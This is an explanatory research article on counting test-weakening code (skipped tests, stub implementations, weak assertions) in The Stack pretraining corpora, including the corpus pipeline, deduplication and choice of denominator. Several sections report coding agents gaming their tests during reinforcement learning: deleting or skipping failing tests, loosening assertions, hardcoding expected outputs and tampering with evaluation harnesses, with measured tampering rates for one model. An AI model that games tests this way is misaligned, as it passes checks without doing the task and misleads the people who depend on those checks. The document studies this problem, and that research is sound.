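# Measuring how often test-weakening patterns occur in code pretraining corpora such as The Stack

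## Test-weakening code and the corpora it ends up in

Test-weakening code lets a program pass its automated tests even though the tests check little or the program does little. For example, a developer may have disabled a test, written a check that can hardly fail, or left a placeholder where a function should do its work. Programmers often have good reasons for this, and the code ends up in public repositories. Companies and research groups copy those repositories into pretraining corpora, the very large collections of text and code on which a language model first trains. AI safety researchers want to know how much test-weakening code these corpora contain because models trained on programming tasks sometimes disable the tests that grade them, and they may learn to do this from code in the corpora.

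The Stack, a series of open source-code corpora, is the natural place to count test-weakening patterns because anyone can download and inspect it. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls it the most influential resource for pretraining code models.

### A test and three ways to weaken it

An automated test is a function that runs other code and compares the result with what the developer expects. Below, `median` returns the middle value of a list with an odd number of entries, and `test_median` checks it.

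```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]

def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, and the test fails if its condition is false. The list is deliberately out of order. If someone deleted the sorting step, `median` would return 1, the middle entry of the unsorted list, and the assertion would fail. A test framework (here pytest, for Python) finds functions like `test_median`, runs them and reports which ones failed.

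A developer who wants a failure to go away without mending `median` can skip the test:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails since the rewrite")
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The added line is a skip marker. pytest now skips the function, so it can no longer make the test suite (all the project's tests) fail, whatever `median` returns. Skip markers also have legitimate uses. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* gives the examples of a test that only makes sense on Windows and a test that needs a database that is currently unavailable. A related marker, `xfail`, tells pytest to expect a failure, perhaps because of a known bug or a missing feature. The test normally still runs, but by default neither the expected failure nor an unexpected pass makes the suite fail.

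The second method leaves the test running and loosens its assertion:

```python
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) is not None
```

`None` is Python's value for "nothing". A version of `median` that doesn't sort its input returns 1, which is not `None`, so the broken function passes the test. Only a crash or a missing return value would make this test fail.

In the third method the test stays as it was, and a stub implementation, a function with a placeholder for a body, replaces the code under test:

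```python
def median(values):
    return 2
```

This passes the original test but is wrong for almost every other list. Other stubs have an empty body or raise a "not implemented" error. The original test would catch those, so the suite passes only if someone also skips the test or marks it as an expected failure. That combination is reasonable in a half-finished project, and the code doesn't show whether the developer plans to come back to it or has given up.

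### Pretraining and rewards for passing tests

In pretraining, a language model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in the corpus, and its parameters are adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. The procedure does not distinguish good code from poor code. After training on enough Python test files, a model gives `skip` a fair probability of following `@pytest.mark.` because human programmers often write it there.

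After pretraining, a model may go through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. Developers search public repositories for a reported issue and the change that fixed it, then reset the repository to a commit (a saved state) from before the fix. They pick tests that fail in that state and pass after the fix. The model receives the issue description and edits the repository without seeing these tests, and its reward depends on whether they pass at the end.

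Passing tests only approximates a correct fix, so a model can earn a high reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. The known methods listed in *Coding or Cheating?* include modifying or deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs (as `return 2` does above), and exiting early with a success status. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that such rewards typically depend only on the final state of the repository, so they don't distinguish honest debugging from a shortcut that ends in the same passing tests. The first example in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of how readily models exploit tests, is an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. According to NIST, the US standards institute, developers of the most advanced models have begun to encounter reward hacking as they rely more on reinforcement learning for work such as software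 development.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, reduced the situation to two files. One, `solution.py`, holds an arithmetic puzzle and a placeholder, `expr = None`, where the model should write an expression that reaches a target number. The other, `test.py`, holds the check. The model can edit both. Training uses a proxy reward:

R_proxy = 1 if `test.py` returns True without error, and 0 otherwise.

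A true reward, R_true, equals 1 only if the expression reaches the original target and uses each of the original numbers exactly once. Training never uses R_true. An attempt counts as reward hacking when R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0. An agent can do this by rewriting the check so that it always returns True, which is an extreme version of the loosened assertion in the `median` example. Real repositories have no second reward that is this easy to compute, and whether the trick earns reward there depends on whether the agent can modify the tests used for grading.

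It is less obvious why a model should try this in the first place. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs, so some attempt has to contain the trick before training can reward it. If a model disables a test in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such attempt among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance that the trick appears at least once in a thousand attempts is about 63%, compared with about 0.1% if p is one in a million. A small difference in how two models behave before reinforcement learning could therefore determine whether the trick appears in the first hours of training or hardly at all.

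The reason to count test-weakening code is the conjecture that a model tries disabling tests early in reinforcement learning because its pretraining corpus contained human code that does so. If that is right, the frequency of such code partly determines p, and removing some of it would be a way to lower p.

Test weakening could have other sources. The task itself may suggest it, since the model can see that a test is failing and that it is allowed to edit the test. Prose in the training data could matter too. Hu, Wright and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, report preliminary experiments in which training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it raised or lowered the rate of reward hacking. Models could also pick up the habit between pretraining and reinforcement learning, during fine-tuning on example solutions. Khalifa and colleagues set out to examine that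 stage.

Separating these stages requires choosing the model carefully, because a model that has already been through reinforcement learning could have learned to game tests there. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The paper dates both to late 2024, when, by its account, the major model families had not yet made reinforcement learning part of their standard training.

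### The Stack, 2022 to 2026

Most developers of code models do not publish their training data, including many who publish their models. The Stack began as a response to this. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, produced the first two versions and trained its own models on them: StarCoderBase on v1 and the StarCoder2 family on v2. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the third version, Nvidia and JetBrains also trained models on earlier versions. A count in The Stack describes material close to what these models trained on, but for most commercial models it is only a proxy for a corpus that outsiders have never seen.

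For v1 of *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 220.92 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity between January 2015 and March 2022, and downloaded 137.36 million of the repositories. These held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were unique. They then kept only code under permissive licences, which place few restrictions on reuse. Across the 30 languages in the first release, this left 3.1 TB of 29.6 TB, about a tenth.

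A percentage for "The Stack v1" needs a release number, because size alone does not identify the release. The 3.1 TB figure is for the first release with near-duplicates (files that are almost copies of one another) included. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, release 1.1 expanded the list to 358 languages and 193 licences, and is 3 TB without near-duplicates. The 6.4 TB figure on the project's website, BigCode's *The Stack*, covers the 358 languages with near-duplicates included.

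The second version changed both the source and the licence rule. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, started from the September 2023 edition of the Software Heritage archive, a non-profit collection of the world's source code, and took the latest state of each GitHub repository's main branch. They included files with no licence alongside permissively licensed ones, and continued to leave out copyleft code, whose licences require derived works to carry the same terms. BigCode had left more than 80% of repositories out of v1 because the licence detector found nothing for them, so v2 added a large body of code from people who never chose a licence. This matters for any comparison over time because their testing habits may not match those of established open-source projects.

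Hugging Face released v3 in 2026 and went back to crawling GitHub directly. The crawl finished on 7 August 2025 and took in 224 million repositories. Hugging Face gives the sizes of all three versions in the dataset card for the v3 training set:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Newest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Source | GitHub | Software Heritage | GitHub |
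| Full corpus | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Deduplicated | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | 2.0 TB, about 550 billion tokens | 15.9 TB, about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

The v3 training set draws on 173 million repositories, and the full corpus covers 770 languages. Lozhkov and colleagues report more than 900 billion tokens for the whole v2 training set, but that total includes GitHub issues, pull requests, documentation and other text as well as source files. The v3 release contains only source code and notebooks.

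The v2 release consisted of file identifiers, so anyone counting patterns had to fetch the contents from a separate archive, whereas v3 includes the text of the files. The v1 files were on GitHub by June 2022, before coding assistants came into wide use, while a crawl from August 2025 contains a good deal of code that AI models wrote or helped to write, as *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes. The conjecture is about human code, but a count in v3 mixes human skip markers with those that earlier models produced.

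### From crawl to training set

The v3 pipeline runs in this order:

1. The crawler downloads one snapshot of each repository's default branch and drops binary files and files above 5 MB.
2. The pipeline converts each file to text, detects its programming language and stores identical files only once.
3. A scanner looks for licences, applies each one to the files in the same part of the repository, and excludes files under non-permissive terms.
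4. An algorithm groups files with largely overlapping text into clusters, from each of which the training set keeps a single file.
5. Quality filters remove files that look like data, machine-generated code or other poor training material.
6. A detection model finds names, emails, passwords, keys and IP addresses, and the pipeline puts placeholders in their stead.
7. A separate step strips outputs and images from Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code with its results.
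8. The pipeline groups the remaining files by repository, so that each row of the training set is one project.

Hugging Face also removes the code of developers who have opted out before it publishes a release.

Each stage can change the share of test-weakening code. An outsider can tell which stage did so by using the full corpus, but not from the training set alone. According to the card for the full corpus in Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, it keeps near-duplicates, each with its cluster number, and the files that the quality filters would remove. An outsider can therefore count skipped tests in all the Python files, count again after keeping one file per cluster, and count a third time after applying the quality filters. The files are partitioned by language, so this does not require downloading all 113.7 TB.

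The effect of the licence stage cannot be measured, because Hugging Face excludes non-permissive files from both the full corpus and the training set. Of the 43.9 billion file entries in the listing, 28.3 billion are what Hugging Face calls "stub entries" (unrelated to stub implementations), which give a file's path but no text to search. The crawler never captured the content of 13.5 billion of these files, mostly because they were binary or too large. The other 14.8 billion are text files whose language the detector could not identify.

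v3 also lacks repository history, because the crawler took each repository as it stood on one day. A researcher counting skipped tests can find `test_median` with a skip marker above it, but can't tell from v3 whether the test ever ran without one.

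## What counts as a weakened test

Researchers have catalogued flawed tests as "test smells" since 2001. *Test Smell Detection Tools* (Aljedaani, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2021) defines these as sub-optimal design choices in test code. Many smells don't affect what a test checks. *PyNose* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 smells for Python, including leftover print statements and unexplained numbers in assertions, and a test with either of these can still catch bugs. A count of test-weakening code needs a narrower list, limited to patterns that can let wrong code pass.

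### Skipped tests, stubs and weak assertions

A skipped test is one whose code is in the file but whose failure cannot make the suite fail, at least under some conditions. The most visible form is a marker, such as `skip`, `skipif` or `xfail` in pytest, or `@Ignore` and `@Disabled` in the Java framework JUnit. Developers also comment out whole tests or hide them from the framework. By default, pytest collects functions whose names begin with `test`, so renaming `test_median` to `old_test_median` stops it from running. In Java, deleting the `@Test` annotation above a method does the same.

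Hidden tests, which lack the `@Test` annotation, are hard to recognise in a single file because they can look like ordinary helper methods. In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues tracked disabled tests through the history of 15 Java systems. They counted a method without `@Test` in a test class as a disabled test only if an earlier or later version had the annotation.

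An early return is less conspicuous than a marker:

```python
def test_median():
    if not os.environ.get("RUN_SLOW_TESTS"):
        return
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

A test function might return before its assertion unless the variable `RUN_SLOW_TESTS` is set. Pytest reports that early return as a pass, whereas it would report a test with a skip marker as skipped. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, study "rotten green tests", which pass although at least one of their assertions never runs. In the data-processing system Apache Flink, they found a test that returns early if a component lacks a certain feature, and it returned early in every run.

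A function counts as a stub implementation if its body is empty, raises a "not implemented" error, or returns a constant where the result should depend on the input. Classifying functions that return constants takes judgment, because a constant can be correct. For example, a `supports_colour` method that returns `False` is complete for a printer that has only black ink. Developers also use "stub" for a stand-in object that feeds fixed data to a test, so that the test needs no network or database. These objects don't count here because they are complete for their purpose.

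A weak assertion leaves the test running, and a failure still counts, but most wrong results pass. It has four common forms:

```python
def test_no_assertion():
    median([3, 1, 2])

def test_always_true():
    assert (median([3, 1, 2]) == 2, "wrong median")

def test_swallowed_exception():
    try:
        assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    except Exception:
        pass

def test_existence_only():
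    assert median([3, 1, 2]) is not None
```

In `test_always_true`, Python reads the parentheses as a tuple (a fixed list of values), and a non-empty tuple counts as true. The author probably wanted to attach an error message and misplaced the parentheses. In `test_swallowed_exception`, the failed assertion raises an exception, which the next two lines catch and discard.

Existing smell definitions fit these forms only roughly. Wang and colleagues' Redundant Assertion smell covers conditions that are always true or always false, but an always-false assertion makes the test fail as soon as it runs. Martinez and colleagues found developers writing `assertTrue(false)` instead of calling JUnit's `fail()` to mark a point that execution should never reach, which doesn't weaken the test. Suboptimal Assert, a smell introduced with PyNose, covers the use of less specific assertion functions. Often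 this affects only the error message. For example, `assertTrue(a == b)` fails in the same cases as `assertEqual(a, b)`.

"No assertion" also needs a careful definition, because a test can check something without an assertion statement. In JUnit 4, a developer can write the expected exception into the `@Test` annotation. The Java detection rule in *On the Distribution of "Simple Stupid Bugs" in Unit Test Files* (2021) therefore flags a test only if it has neither an assertion nor an expected exception in its annotation. A test may also call a helper function that contains the assertions, possibly in another file.

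Existence checks are the least settled form of weakened test because whether they are weak depends on the function. Asserting that the result `is not None` is a weak test of `median`, since the correct number is easy to work out. The same assertion may be the right check for a function that looks up a user and returns `None` if the user doesn't exist.

Some tests check nothing but match none of these forms. Martinez and colleagues describe one in Alibaba's Sentinel library that loops over a list and asserts something about each entry. The list is always empty, so the assertion never runs. They could detect this because their tool runs the tests, whereas a corpus count is based only on the text.

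### Weak and weakened

All of these are descriptions of a test as it stands in one file, which makes it a weak test. A weakened test is one that checked more in an earlier version than it does now. Suppose two repositories have the following histories for the assertion in `test_median`:

| | Repository A | Repository B |
|---|---|---|
| First version | `assert median([3, 1, 2]) is not None` | `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` |
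| Current version | `assert median([3, 1, 2]) is not None` | `assert median([3, 1, 2]) is not None` |

The developer of A wrote a quick check on the first day and never improved it, while the developer of B had a proper check and loosened it when `median` broke. If the rest of the two files is the same, the files are now identical, and a detector that uses only the text must classify them the same way. The Stack v3 pipeline stores identical files once, so the corpus would hold a single copy for both repositories.

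The number of weak tests is not an upper limit on the number of weakened ones, because weakening doesn't always leave a test that looks weak. The developer of B could instead have changed the expected value from 2 to 1 to match what the broken function returns. The resulting line, `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 1`, looks like a strict assertion. A developer could also delete one of three assertions and leave a test that looks ordinary, or delete the whole test and leave nothing to find.

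Commit history shows which tests were deleted, but a deletion alone does not show that the test suite was weakened. In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha examined 449,592 commits in seven projects and confirmed 24,431 deleted tests by hand. In the six projects for which they report reasons, 91.4% of the deleted tests were obsolete because the code they tested had also been removed. Another 7% were passing tests, which they class as redundant, although a fifth of those deletions reduced the suite's coverage or the number of artificial bugs it caught. Only 1.6% were failing tests, all of them placeholders in one project. These projects therefore offer almost no human precedent for the opening example of *ImpossibleBench*, in which an agent deletes failing tests to avoid fixing a bug. However, the projects are long-lived and popular, and student or hobby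 code may look different.

History alone also doesn't show whether a change weakened or strengthened a test. Milanese (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) from 391 Java repositories in *Testing with Coding Agents*. The odds that a pull request modified existing tests were 24–30% lower if a coding agent had contributed to it, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23–49% lower. A modification can tighten a test as well as loosen it, so neither figure measures how often tests were weakened. Both figures also cover only merged changes, so they leave out changes that agents attempted and developers rejected.

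### Legitimate and evasive uses

Using one of these patterns is evasive if it hides a failure that the test is meant to reveal. Other uses are legitimate, but the code can look exactly the same.

Kim and colleagues examined 349 disabled tests by hand to find out why they had been disabled. Most had been failing, but developers also disabled tests while restructuring code or because tests depended on one another. Many tests stayed disabled after the bug was fixed, and developers never re-enabled 41% of all the disabled tests in the study. A skip marker in a corpus may therefore remain after the reason for it is gone, and the developer who added it in good faith may have forgotten it.

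A test marked `skipif(sys.platform == "win32")` is skipped only on Windows, so a bug that affects all systems still makes the suite fail on Linux. But a skip condition can go out of date. An example in pytest's documentation skips one case if the Python version is 3.0 or later, with the reason "py2k". That made sense while people still used Python 2, but the case never runs on any current version.

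`xfail` is mainly used for known bugs. *How and why I use pytest's xfail* (2021) argues that an expected failure documents the bug, serves as an acceptance criterion for the fix, and shows that the test fails while the bug is there. With `strict=True`, an unexpected pass makes the suite fail, so whoever fixes the bug has to deal with the marker. With `run=False`, pytest doesn't execute the test, so the marker amounts to a skip.

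In test-driven development, programmers write tests before the code. Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation*, describe this practice in OpenWorm, a project that simulates a roundworm. Its developers often add tests for biological data before the data is in the database and skip them until it arrives. Without skips or expected failures, the automated system that checks each contribution would reject all the early ones. If the project had stopped halfway, the leftover skips would look the same as skips left by a developer who had given up on a failing test.

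Stubs have honest uses as well. A base class may define a method only so that its subclasses can replace it:

```python
class Estimator:
    def fit(self, data):
        raise NotImplementedError
```

An abstract base class can match the definition of a stub even when it is finished. Python's `@abstractmethod` decorator would identify it as abstract, but many programmers leave the decorator out, and the subclasses that implement the methods may be in other files. Programming courses also publish exercises with blank function bodies, often alongside a complete set of tests. These tests are not weakened, and they fail until the student fills in the bodies.

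A smoke test calls some code and passes unless the code crashes. It matches the "no assertion" form, but it still catches crashes, and for a program that draws a window it may be the only test that takes little effort. Martinez and colleagues label smoke tests separately and don't count them as rotten.

Test frameworks have to test their own skipping. A typical test of this kind writes a small test file from a string, runs it, and asserts that the framework reported one skip. The skip marker in the string is input data, and the test around it is strict. Teaching material can also contain these patterns without weakening a real test. For example, pytest's documentation includes a demonstration file that doesn't test any software. All seven of its tests are expected failures, and five consist only of `assert 0`.

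### Counting by form alone

The simplest policy is to count every matching pattern regardless of motive, since a file rarely shows why its author skipped a test. This makes the count reproducible. It also suits pretraining, because the model learns from the file's text and has no access to the author's intentions.

Researchers who study agents sometimes make the same choice. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents problems with faulty tests and fixed an "act-based" definition before analysing the results. Any attempt in which the agent modified the test files counted as reward hacking, even if the solution was correct. An automatic comparison of the files could detect such changes, but Gomez needed a language model judge to spot hardcoded answers.

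That rule is easier to defend in an experiment than in a corpus. Developers edit tests in public repositories as part of their job, whereas Gomez's agents had to solve a programming problem that did not involve editing the tests.

A stronger objection to counting by form alone is that, during pretraining, a model learns how likely a skip marker is in a given context, including the reason and condition next to it. A thousand Windows skips mainly teach a model to write `skip` around code that doesn't work on Windows. Reward hacking concerns how likely the model is to write `skip` after a test has failed, and `reason="fails since the rewrite"` is much closer to that situation. If platform skips make up most of the total, a count by form alone could be large and have little bearing on the conjecture. Removing all the flagged files from a training set would also remove good examples of developers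 openly recording a known bug.

The objection is convincing, but annotators can address it without guessing motives. They can label reasons and conditions separately, since both appear in the text. A researcher can then report the total for each form along with narrower counts, such as unconditional skips whose stated reason is a failure.

### A labeling guide

Four labels are enough for the cases above.

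**Form.** Record which of the listed forms the code matches, and record each one if there are several. Ignore matches inside strings.

The **stated reason** label comes from the marker's `reason` argument, a comment beside the code or the function's docstring. If none of these gives a reason, the label is "none", even if a reason could be inferred. Similarly, the rule *JUnit4 @Ignored and JUnit5 @Disabled annotations should be used to disable tests*, from the code-checking company SonarSource, flags an ignored test only if no comment explains the skip. A stated reason may be false or out of date, so the label can't establish the developer's actual reason.

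The record for each pattern should include the condition under which it applies and whether that condition can still be false on a current version of the language. If it can't, the pattern counts as unconditional, as the "py2k" example does today.

The measurement should record each pattern's scope, which may be one set of inputs, one function, a class or a whole file. In pytest, one line that sets `pytestmark` can skip every test in a file. An example in the pytest documentation runs a function with seven sets of inputs and puts a marker on three of them, so most of the test is intact.

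Applied to the earlier examples, the guide gives these labels:

| Code | Form | Stated reason | Condition | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `skip(reason="fails since the rewrite")` | skip marker | failure | none | function |
| `skipif(sys.platform == "win32")` above a class | skip marker | none | Windows | class |
| `xfail(reason="bug 110", strict=True)` | expected failure, strict | known bug | none | function |
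| OpenWorm test that waits for data | skip marker | unfinished work, if stated | none | function |
| `fit` in the base class | stub, raises an error | none | none | function |
| Exercise with "your code here" | stub, empty body | exercise | none | function |
| Smoke test | no assertion | none | none | function |

The stated reason for the platform skip is "none" because the condition already explains the skip, so a count of unexplained skips should exclude such cases.

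### Agreement between annotators

Two people with the same guide will still disagree about some tests. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that both annotators labeled the same way, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

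The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare patterns. Suppose two annotators review the same 1,000 tests and each marks 50 as having weak assertions, with 30 marked by both. They disagree about 40 tests, so p_o is 0.96. By chance they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 of the tests. Kappa is then 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58, which is much weaker agreement than the 96% suggests.

Disagreement of this kind also limits how precise the estimate can be. Both annotators found weak assertions in the same 3% of the tests, and at least one of them did in 7%. Sampling 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would cut the random sampling error to a tenth but would not narrow that gap. Only a clearer definition can do that, for example one with a rule on when `is not None` counts as weak. The same limit applies to a detector, because researchers measure its errors against the annotators' labels.

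Bhatta and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 when two of them checked 27,641 candidate deletions, which took about a month and eleven days. They were judging a factual question, whether a test had been deleted or just moved, and could consult the code changes and commit messages. Raters would probably agree less about whether an assertion is too weak, and even less about the motive for a change.

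*Machine Learning-Based Test Smell Detection* (2022) describes a plan for reaching agreement on more subjective labels. Two inspectors label a subset of tests, compute kappa, and repeat with new subsets until agreement is strong. They then split the remaining test cases, out of a total of more than 12,550. Some labels may still be subjective, so the plan includes a check by experienced developers. This check is useful because two people who have learned from each other's answers can reach a high kappa by following a convention that nobody else shares.

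### The same patterns in coding agents

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, classifies the shortcuts that coding agents take during training tasks. Three of its seven categories overlap with the patterns defined here:

| Pattern in a corpus | Category for agents | Evidence listed there |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | Test-oracle tampering | adds `skip` or `xfail` |
| Weak assertion | Test-oracle tampering | weakens assertions |
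| Tests switched off in a settings file | Evaluation-harness tampering | changes `pytest.ini`, timeouts or test selection |
| Stub that returns the expected value | Visible-test overfitting | branches on sample inputs or expected strings |

Stubs with empty bodies or "not implemented" errors have no separate category, presumably because they rarely pass a test. The settings-file row does not meet the definition of a skipped test because nothing in the test file changes, so a corpus study should count it separately, if at all. The four remaining categories concern how the agent gets information or makes decisions, such as searching the web for the original fix, and leave no typical pattern in the code.

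The Qwen team found that one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, tampered with the test oracle in 3.69% of attempts, tampered with the evaluation harness in 8.25% and overfit to visible tests in 30%. Attempts with test-oracle tampering passed the final tests 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The tampering may have helped little because the team had already closed several loopholes in the environment, or the model may have tampered mainly on tasks it was failing anyway.

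Motive is again hard to judge here, even though the team had a full record of each attempt. The paper's example of test-oracle tampering is an agent that added a new file to the tests of the web framework Django, apparently to reproduce a bug. The paper counts this because a leftover file could affect the grading, whatever the agent intended. Its example of harness tampering is an agent that planned to skip some tests for the browser qutebrowser on versions of a library where a feature doesn't work. The paper notes that such changes must be distinguished from legitimate compatibility gating.

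The agent categories of weakened tests also describe edits. The record of an attempt shows `skip` being added, while a file in The Stack only contains `skip`. Some of the listed edits don't leave even a marker like that. For example, test-oracle tampering includes replacing a stored expected output with whatever the program now produces. Developers do the same after an intentional change, and in both cases the corpus contains only the new output.

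## What the percentage is a percentage of

Measuring how common skipped tests are in a corpus requires choosing a unit, a total and a weight, even if annotators have labeled every skipped test correctly. The unit is the thing to count, such as a file or a test function. The total is the set of units counted in the denominator. The weight is how much each unit contributes. For example, a long file can count the same as a short one or in proportion to its length, and a file with 200 extra copies on GitHub can count once or 201 times.

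### Six shares of one small corpus

A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 files from 50 repositories, with a million tokens in all. Of these files, 100 are test files, and they contain 1,000 test functions. Thirty of the functions, in 15 files from four repositories, have a skip marker. Those 15 files contain 24,000 tokens, of which 1,800 belong to the skipped functions.

| Share | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
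|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a skip, among all files | 15 / 1,000 | 1.5% | How many files would a filter lose by dropping every file with a skip? |
| Files with a skip, among test files | 15 / 100 | 15% | How often does a test file contain at least one skipped test? |
| Skipped functions, among test functions | 30 / 1,000 | 3% | How many of the tests that developers keep are switched off? |
| Tokens in files with a skip | 24,000 / 1,000,000 | 2.4% | How much training text would the filter lose? |
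| Tokens in skipped functions | 1,800 / 1,000,000 | 0.18% | How much of the training text is skipped test code? |
| Repositories with a skip | 4 / 50 | 8% | How widespread is the practice among projects? |

The highest figure is more than eighty times the lowest, and both are correct.

The share of test files that contain a skip marker depends on how many tests each file has. If every test had an independent 3% chance of a skip marker, 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26% of files with ten tests would contain at least one, as would 60% of files with thirty tests. (The invented corpus has only 15% because each file with any markers has two.) A language whose programmers write long test files will therefore look worse on this measure even if they skip tests no more often than anyone else. The share of test functions that are skipped doesn't have this problem, but computing it requires counting functions rather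 than markers, since a single `pytestmark` line can skip a whole file.

The conjecture that models learn to disable tests from human code is about failing tests, so the most relevant figure would be the share of failing tests that developers skipped. No choice of denominator can recover this figure from the corpus, because the files don't show which tests have failed. If developers skipped 30 of the 1,000 tests, and all 30 had failed, they skipped 75% of failing tests if 40 had ever failed and 5% if 600 had. The files are the same in both cases. Of the six percentages, the share of test functions is the closest to what the conjecture needs, because it approximates how often a skip marker comes before a test.

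Stub implementations mostly occur outside tests, so they need a different denominator, naturally all non-test functions. Weak assertions can be measured as a share of test functions or of assertions. A single figure for all three patterns therefore has to be a share of files or tokens, which all three have in common.

The measurement also needs a rule for what counts as a test file. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to give each file in a large code corpus one of seven roles. Their test role covers tests as well as fixtures, mocks and other test support. If the invented corpus had 20 such support files with no test functions, counting them as test files would lower the share of test files with a test-weakening pattern from 15% to 12.5%. A classifier that gives each file only one role also misses tests in files whose main role is something else.

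In the same study, categories of Python files had different shares of files and tokens. General tools and libraries made up 52.80% of files and an estimated 59.03% of tokens. Files devoted to algorithms made up 3.70% of files but only 1.68% of tokens, because they are short. Similarly, weighting by tokens would raise or lower the share of files with skipped tests depending on whether those files are longer or shorter than average.

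Counting by repository gives a calculator project with three commits, one of the first entries in the preview of the v3 training set, the same weight as a framework with thousands of tests. Many small projects have no tests at all, so it is worth reporting the share among repositories with tests as well. Version 1 has a further problem. If a file occurs in several repositories, BigCode shows only the first in alphabetical order, so a repository's name affects which files it appears to contain. (Files from one repository also tend to resemble each other, which widens the margin of error when a study samples files.)

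A token share describes what a model saw only if training drew equally on all parts of the corpus. The StarCoder2 models were trained for between 4.5 and 5.3 passes over their data, which left every share unchanged, but selective sampling can change them. Lozhkov and colleagues cut Java from 480 GB to 200 GB and kept Python at about 191 GB. If 2% of the Java text and 1% of the Python text came from files with a skip, the combined share would fall from 1.7% to 1.5%, even though the share within each language stayed the same. Hugging Face also caps JavaScript, HTML, XML and JSON in the v3 training set at a fixed number of bytes each, and samples from repositories above 1.5 GB. Reporting each language separately avoids most of this distortion.

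### How a pipeline finds near-duplicates

Programmers often copy files by forking repositories, pasting code and committing whole libraries into their own projects. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash, a short value computed from the content. The full v3 corpus stores each distinct file once, with a list of the repositories that contain it, so a researcher can count each distinct file once or count every copy.

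Files that differ by a few characters have different hashes, so finding them takes more work. The method in v2 and v3 starts by splitting each file into tokens and listing every run of five consecutive tokens, called a 5-gram. These tokens are not the ones a language model uses. If they are words and numbers without punctuation, the line `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` has six tokens and two 5-grams:

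- assert, median, 3, 1, 2
- median, 3, 1, 2, 2

The similarity of two files is the number of distinct 5-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. This is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 for files with the same 5-grams and 0 for files with none in common. v2 and v3 treat files as near-duplicates if J is at least 0.7.

Computing J for every pair among billions of files is impractical, so the pipeline estimates it from short signatures, using a technique called MinHash. A hash function assigns a number to each 5-gram, in effect putting them in random order, and the pipeline records the smallest number in each file. *Senatus* (2021), a paper on searching for similar code, explains that the probability that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each 5-gram in the two files is equally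 likely to come first in the random order, and the smallest numbers match only if the first 5-gram is in both files.

One hash function gives only a match or a mismatch. v3 uses 256 hash functions, and the share that match estimates J. For a true similarity of 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 256), or about 0.03, so the estimate for a pair close to the threshold can fall on either side of it.

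Comparing all the signatures with each other would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and looks only at pairs of files that agree on a whole band. Such a pair is called a candidate. The probability that two files with similarity J become one is

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

The pipeline then links the near-duplicates and treats each connected group as a cluster. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C are less similar than the threshold. v3 also checks the estimated similarity of candidates, but Hugging Face's documentation places this check before the clustering in one passage and after it in another, so it is unclear whether v3 still groups A with C in such cases.

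From each cluster, the v3 training set keeps the file from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks or likes). Ties go to the repository with more forks, then to a permissive licence, then to the oldest repository. The pipeline does not index files with fewer than five tokens, so they have no cluster.

### What removal does to a count of skipped tests

Suppose 200 other projects copy one of the 15 files with a skip in the invented corpus, each making small changes. The corpus now has 1,200 files, and 215 of them (17.9%) contain a skip. Keeping one file from each cluster of near-duplicates brings the share back to 1.5%.

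The first figure describes what is on GitHub and applies to models trained on the raw files. The second describes distinct files and applies to models trained on data with near-duplicates removed.

Removing duplicates can also raise the share. If the 200 copies had been of a file without a skip, the share would have been 15 of 1,200, or 1.25%, before removal and 1.5% after.

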